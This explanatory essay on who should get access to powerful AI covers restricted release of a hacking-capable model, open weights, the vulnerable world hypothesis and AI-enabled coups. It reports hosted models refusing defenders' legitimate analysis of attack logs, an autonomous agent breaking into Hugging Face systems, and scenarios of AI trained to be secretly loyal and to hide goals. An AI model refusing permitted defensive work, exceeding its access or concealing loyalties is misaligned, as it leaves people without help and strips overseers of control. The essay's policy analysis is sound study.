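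Access widened over the following months. In August, Anthropic began to offer Mythos 5 through security products that run it in the background. A customer might receive a suggested repair, but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. This arrangement also partly addresses Commey's problem of opportunistic users, since it gives defenders most of what they need and attackers little.

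By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, and security teams across the industry could apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

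### What defenders did with their head start

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

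Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read these projects' code, and they often depend on volunteers. The table shows the serious flaws at each stage from discovery to repair.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Were real | 1,587 |
| Were real and serious | 1,094 |
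| Anthropic had told the maintainers about | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because the maintainers had asked for them.)

Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Including less serious flaws, they had repaired 97 out of 1,596, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. These rates are low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were only a few weeks old. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't design repairs fast enough.

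In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest otherwise, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. AISI's tests don't resolve the disagreement, because they mainly show that Mythos was better at carrying out whole attacks.

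Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies repairing their own code rather than reporting flaws to volunteers and waiting. The flaws may have been easier ones, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models, but it suggests that having staff to make repairs mattered more than having the strongest model.

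Later help has focused on repairs. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, but it pays in credits for Claude, which can draft repairs that volunteers must still find time to review. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations best placed to act. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone had repaired the flaws.

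Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is roughly as good at hacking as Mythos 5, around November. Partners who got access in April had about seven months before anyone could download an equivalent, and those who got it in June had about five. A British bank still waiting for access in mid-July could have had four months at most.

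### The defenders whose AI refused to help

Safeguards can also fail defenders during an attack. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models. Commey uses the company's own reports to describe the response.

The agent had left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's staff wanted to know what it had done and which passwords and keys it had reached, but reading the records by hand would have taken too long. They used their own AI agents instead, at first with leading models from commercial providers, which Hugging Face didn't name.

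The hosted models refused to analyse the records, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, apparently because the providers' safeguards treated a request to analyse an attack like a request to carry one out. Hugging Face then analysed the records with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials and other evidence inside the company.

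The attacking agent had a strong model with few restrictions, while safeguards on hosted models blocked the defenders. The break-in came out of OpenAI's own security tests, which ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI traced it mainly to a research model that only its own staff could use.

This is one incident, and nobody compared how several models handled the same records. Nobody knows how often hosted models refuse this kind of work or how long it takes to get an exception. The case also doesn't show that releasing more models would have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it had the hardware and specialists to start running another model during an emergency, which a dental practice could not have done.

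Hugging Face recommended keeping providers' safeguards and having a tested open-weight model ready for work that hosted models refuse. Commey suggests that providers could also create an emergency mode for approved responders, with records of everything they do and a review afterwards. That would help smaller organisations more, because they could hire an approved firm instead of running a model themselves. But criminals would try to steal the approved firm's account.

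### What developers keep to themselves

Even the most favoured partner gets a model later than its developer does. The public first heard of Mythos in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post that had been published by accident. The model was already in testing, and company documents called it "by far the most powerful" that Anthropic had developed. Shares in several security companies fell between 5% and 11% on the news, which suggests how valuable it can be to know about an unreleased model.

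In the weeks before the April launch, Anthropic and some partners used Mythos Preview to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic reported them so that others could fix them. A developer with worse intentions could have exploited the flaws, and nobody outside the company would have known that such a model existed.

Outside testing reduces this danger only if testers get access to the model in time. Anthropic reportedly gave Britain's AI Security Institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time the company had left the institute out of such tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

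Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access. Commey points out that a developer keeps its subscription revenue, its usage data and its customers' dependence whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Most of the harm from restriction falls on defenders who lack access. A developer may therefore restrict access more than is good for society. It can also release too much, if free weights hurt a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on other people.

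### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

The worst use of an exclusive model would be to take over a country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could eventually do this with AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. According to the paper, the main danger would come from heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

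A coup fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could slowly lose that kind of power as AI takes over their jobs, while Forethought focuses on someone deliberately exploiting the change.

A leader could gain power through AI systems made openly loyal to them. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers during an international crisis. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

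The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose AI systems do most of the research at an AI company, and its chief executive tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then pass that loyalty on to the next, until the army buys AI systems that are loyal to him, without any other employee having to know. Researchers have already built small-scale examples of models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

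Exclusive access makes both of these easier, because the person with the best AI can hide a loyalty that everyone else's AI is too weak to find. More directly, a company could also design weapons without human staff who might alert the public, or hack into robots the army already uses. The plotters might not need most of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

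### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or with creating hidden loyalties. It also wants outsiders to inspect the models, their training data and their training code. It says AI companies need security strong enough to stop their own executives from getting a version without safeguards. It also says governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup.

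Several independent inspectors are much more likely than one to find a hidden loyalty. If each has a 30% chance of finding it, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five will. But they have to use different methods, or they will all tend to miss the same things.

Forethought also recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that nobody has them alone. This is much more limited than open access. A legislature, a court and a few rival companies could check on a developer without any criminal getting the model.

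Each additional recipient of a restricted model gives criminals another way to reach it. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance per year of letting a criminal in, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10% with ten recipients and 87% with 200. The damage is smaller if the model stays on the developer's computers, because the developer can cut off the intruder. However, the developer can also use that control to cut off inspectors.

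### How convincing is the danger?

The whole argument depends on AI much more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025, and most of it also depends on armies and governments handing important jobs to AI. Forethought says many researchers and industry leaders find such AI plausible within five to ten years, but that people disagree widely about this. Building a robot army in secret would be especially hard, because such an army needs factories, parts and deliveries, which are much harder to hide than a computer program. Hacking somebody else's robots avoids that problem, but only works once armies rely on robots.

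Competition is another reason for doubt. The most dramatic scenarios require one developer to have an overwhelming advantage, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have models of similar quality and comparable amounts of compute. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous, but argues that one company could pull ahead quickly once AI does the research, and that executives and officials could abuse their positions even if several companies had similar capabilities.

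A determined leader could also remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this for many safeguards, but replies that some can't be undone without other people's agreement, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never think of trying. This reply is reasonable for a chief executive, who has a board, a government and competitors to worry about, but less reassuring for a president who controls the agencies meant to do the checking.

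The June 2026 order shows how much power a government has over AI companies. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was complying. A government could use this power to stop a chief executive who is planning a coup, but it could also use it to decide which of its own supporters get the best AI. That same month, according to Commey, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to make sure that no supplier could disable the AI systems they depend on. This is sensible protection for an army at war, but it also means that the company that built those systems couldn't switch them off if a president turned them against the country.

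## Would widely shared AI produce a stable balance of power?

If exclusive control of the best AI could help somebody seize a country, an obvious remedy is to prevent anyone from having exclusive control. Supporters of wide access also expect the sharing itself to keep people safe, because the many people who have the AI will check one another. Critics answer that somebody may still be able to do terrible damage, even if nobody can rule everyone else.

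### The case for sharing

In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it could never be good for everyone, however carefully its developer trained it. In his view, if many people and institutions had superintelligence, they would compete and block one another's worst plans, and none would dominate.

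He also imagines one person with a superintelligent hacker that could break into almost any computer system. If everybody had one, he argues, people would use them to repair their systems, which would become safer than they are today. This differs from the lawyer example, in which each side's lawyer answers the other's in court. A second hacker does nothing to stop the first, so the safety comes entirely from the repairs.

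Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made an earlier version of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal to license the most powerful models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee would have to deny the public the model itself and allow only a narrow service. The few organisations with the full model would then have an enormous advantage, which would also help them build the next one. Everyone who wants money or power would try to join them, by stealing the weights, spending $100 million or so on their own model, or getting a senior job at a company that has one. Howard fears that the winners could become more powerful than any state.

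Howard's alternative is to trust the public with AI, as societies eventually did with education and the vote. He accepts that there will be "Bad Guys" but expects most people to use AI to create and protect. Access to hosted models has turned out broader than he feared, since anyone with a credit card can now use an AI agent. The scramble by banks and governments to get Claude Mythos is closer to the narrow access he predicted.

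Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland could leave most decisions to its regions partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, while the open steppes of Eurasia were much worse places for self-government. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that protect them without a central authority, such as secure phone chips, air filters and fast vaccines. He calls this programme "d/acc", where *d* stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration.

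In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin criticises people who want to spread powerful technology but pay too little attention to defence. He argues that where attack is easier than defence, this approach leaves the world exposed to catastrophe, or to somebody who offers protection and then stays in charge permanently. Zuckerberg expects sharing to produce good defences, whereas Buterin thinks sharing is safe only if people also build defences.

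### Access is not the same as open weights

Zuckerberg promises everyone free or affordable access to superintelligence, but he doesn't promise to publish all of Meta's models. In the essay, he says Meta will resume releasing "some" open-source models. Axios reported that besides Muse Glimmer, Meta planned to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. In his 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg had written that Meta would be careful about what it chose to open.

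Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg presents this as a limit on his own power, and it may be a useful one. But he also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and a founder with enough votes can replace directors who disagree with him.

Whether people have a model's weights or only access to it matters for a balance of power. A billion people whose agents run on Meta's computers can check one another, but they can't easily check Meta, which can cut them off. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, points out that Zuckerberg's essay praises decentralisation although Meta is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Zuckerberg answers that several leading developers should compete, and says the most dangerous course would be for developers to train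 powerful models and keep them for themselves.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, so they are relying on the urn containing no black ball.

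Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have banned research or confiscated glass, but the secret would have come out, and some people would have used the bomb. For almost any terrible act, a small fraction of people would commit it out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves. A large enough population is likely to include at least one such person.

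The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- No reliable global authority can make states cooperate.
- People and states have a wide range of motives.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

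A weapon doesn't have to be very easy to make for the argument to hold. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success anywhere would be enough to end it.

If the hypothesis is right, people may be unsafe even when nobody can dominate. Each additional person with the AI makes it harder for anyone to rule the world, because a would-be ruler has to overcome everybody else. But someone who wants to release a disease has to succeed only once, and a million peaceful neighbours with the same AI make no difference unless they can stop the release or treat the victims.

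Open Forum's *Balance of terror* (2026), by David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, applies this objection to Zuckerberg. Wroe compares him to American gun advocates who say a good guy with a gun will stop a bad one. Strategists built careers on working out how two nuclear powers could avoid destroying each other, whereas Zuckerberg's balance would have 8.3 billion players. Wroe adds that even if this balance eventually became stable, a period of "carnage" could come first.

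Bostrom's general solution requires real-time surveillance of everyone and much stronger global government, which is close to what Howard fears most. Howard argues that controlling AI development would mean policing personal computers, since gamers around the world could join up to train a model. Both think fully effective control would be extremely intrusive, but they disagree about whether the alternative is worse.

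### A million holders or five

Suppose a million people have an AI that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If only five organisations have the AI and each has a 1% chance, which is 10,000 times higher than each person's, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%.

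These inputs are invented. The calculation assumes that holders act independently, that no defence stops them and that one success is enough. Changing the inputs can reverse the result.

| Who has the AI | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| A million people, no defence | 63% |
| A million people, defences stop 90% of attempts | 10% |
| A million people, defences stop 99% | 1% |
| A billion people, defences stop 99% | Almost 100% |
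| Five organisations, 1% each | 5% |
| Five organisations, 20% each | 67% |

Defences have to stop about 95% of attempts to make a million holders as safe as five, and 99.995% to make a billion holders as safe. A defence that is good enough for a limited release may therefore be far too weak for a universal one.

The last row shows what happens if the few holders have a reason to attack. Bostrom notes that a handful of actors with nuclear weapons is not so alarming if only one in a million such actors would strike first, but it is alarming if striking first is the best way to survive. Ordinary leaders might then do it, and keeping the number of holders small does not protect anyone.

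The few can also kill more people per attack than the many. Suppose a successful attack by one of the million kills 10,000 people, while an attack by one of the five large organisations kills 10 million. The million then cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year and the five cause 500,000, even though the five attack a twentieth as often. Limiting AI to five holders would not be safe for long either, because an average of one attack every 20 years means about a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade.

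If a catastrophe takes more than one attack, the million look much safer. With an average of one attack a year, the chance of five or more in the same year is only about 0.4%. A country that can cope with four simultaneous power cuts may therefore do well, but attacks could also come in groups, because Bostrom expects the first one to give other people the idea. If all the attacks came in one year out of ten, the average yearly chance of a catastrophe that takes only one attack would fall from 63% to about 10%, but there would be about ten attacks at once in the bad year.

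Releasing the AI to a million people doesn't take it away from the five organisations that already have it, so sharing raises the total risk unless it also makes those five less dangerous. Zuckerberg argues that it does. Suppose widespread access cuts each organisation's annual chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1%, because the public can now resist. If defences stop 99% of individuals' attempts, the total risk is about 1.5% a year, well below the 5% before release. If they stop only 90%, the total is about 10%, double the risk before release.

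Nobody knows the true chance per person. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that he has never seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. He also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy. Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem. These are good reasons to doubt any particular number, but weaker reasons to expect the past rate to continue, because an attacker needs both the will and the ability, and AI could raise the ability. Bostrom points out that both Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

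### What a stable balance needs

A stable balance among many holders of powerful AI seems to require that defence keeps pace with attack, that others can identify and deter attackers, and that no one gains a runaway lead.

| Condition | Most plausible for | Least plausible for |
|---|---|---|
| Defence keeps pace | Software that its maker updates automatically | Engineered diseases, and old software that nobody updates |
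| Others can identify and deter attackers | Open attacks by states and large companies | Anonymous attacks, and attackers who don't fear death or prison |
| Nobody gets a runaway lead | AI that improves gradually and that rivals can copy | AI that rapidly improves itself |

Defenders have the best prospects in software, although slow organisations will probably suffer first. Zuckerberg expects security to improve decisively once AI can prove that most of the world's code is safe.

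Defenders may not have a cure when a biological attack begins, so they need protection that works against many diseases. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and better ventilation and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of infected people then find out early and stay home before infecting anyone, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. Buterin imagines something similar for 2042, with pocket air testers that detect a new virus from a single breath. These measures work even if nobody knows who released the disease or why. But most buildings don't have such filters, and people would still have to install them even if everyone had a better AI model.

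Deterrence worked between the United States and the Soviet Union because each could expect the other to strike back. Bostrom describes how submarines helped from the mid-1960s, since neither side could be sure of destroying them in a first strike. But the number of relationships to keep stable grows much faster than the number of parties. Two powers have one relationship, today's nine nuclear states have 36, and a million people would have about 500 billion.

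Ordinary citizens mostly rely on the police rather than on deterring one another. Zuckerberg wants the police to stay stronger than criminals, but he also wants a balance that favours individuals over governments. These aims are compatible if the state is stronger than any one person but weaker than its citizens acting together, which is roughly how a democracy works. AI could upset that arrangement by letting a government govern without its citizens' cooperation.

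Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish. A missile can usually be traced to where it was launched, but Buterin warns that somebody could release an artificial plague without anyone being able to tell who made it. The people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual wouldn't care much about punishment even if they could be identified. Deterrence is therefore most useful against states and against criminals who want to enjoy their money, and least useful against the people who worry Bostrom most.

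### When one AI outgrows the rest

Zuckerberg's essay contains the strongest objection to his own theory. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. With only 1% of the world's compute, it would then have slightly more capacity than the other 99% combined, so sharing everybody else's models would not restore the balance.

Even a short delay in copying can give the leader a large advantage if AI improves fast enough. Suppose rivals copy every advance five months later. The leader is then about 1.3 times as efficient as its rivals if efficiency doubles every year, but 32 times as efficient if it doubles every month.

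Zuckerberg suggests that several developers might reach self-improvement at about the same time. He also wants Meta, its rivals and cloud companies to build so much compute that they can keep up with self-improving AI while devoting most of their capacity to people's own goals. This could work, but only if a few very large companies keep to that division of compute, which gets harder as competition increases. A company that secretly moved compute from its customers to self-improvement could pull ahead, and Zuckerberg himself acknowledges that any developer that doesn't devote substantial compute to self-improvement will fall behind.

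The technology newsletter Platformer objects that the essay treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, even though people may be unable to control the systems at all. Zuckerberg answers this kind of worry by saying billions of people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so wide adoption would show that developers had solved the problem. This is unconvincing because people can trust a product that works well every day and still be wrong about what it would do in a rare situation, or with much more power.

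### Sharing some abilities and delaying others

Most people in this debate take a position between sharing everything and locking everything up. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* reports that, in a July newspaper article, Zuckerberg wanted broad access to AI for cybersecurity but said governments and institutions should coordinate on biological risks. Wroe takes the exception for biological risks as proof that the balance is unreliable. It could also be a sensible distinction, because damage to software is easier to repair than harm to people. But then the safety comes from good defences, as Buterin argues, and Zuckerberg has to show case by case that they exist.

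His August essay is less cautious in one respect. It says society should change its approach to biology if harmful examples appear. Waiting for such examples is reasonable when the harms are small, because people can learn from them, but the first example could be a pandemic.

The two camps come closest to agreeing on physical controls. Bostrom suggests a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so the public wouldn't need its own machines. Zuckerberg wants governments to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. Howard would rather secure sensitive equipment, such as DNA printers, than restrict everyone's computers. These controls could considerably reduce the risk from open models without restricting who may use AI, but they do nothing about hacking.

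Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release for the models themselves. Developers would publish a model's weights only if there were credible evidence that society can manage the risks, and would share more dangerous models with fewer people. Özcan and colleagues argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and warn that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it.

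Delaying release helps if defences improve in the meantime. Suppose defences now stop half of all attempts and will stop 95% in two years. Releasing the AI to a million people today gives a 63% chance of a catastrophe over those two years, while leaving it with the five organisations until then gives about 10%. If defences don't improve, however, waiting only postpones the danger. Defenders may also need access to the AI to make the improvements.

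In Buterin's online polls, large majorities said that if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to use, they would prefer a ten-year delay to a monopoly, whichever monopolist the question named. The voters were not a representative sample, but the result suggests a compromise in which nobody gets the technology early. Buterin's version is a "soft pause" for emergencies, which would cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The bodies could stop all the chips or none, so they couldn't favour one country, and consumer computers would be exempt.

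Tiers are easiest to enforce on hosted models, where a provider can answer chemistry homework questions and block requests for help with weapons. Open weights make this much harder. The knowledge that helps someone repair a program also helps someone attack it, and Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro largely failed. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. Physical controls and better defences weaken that claim, but it is hard to refute where they are missing. Tiered release also needs nearly every leading developer to take part because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.
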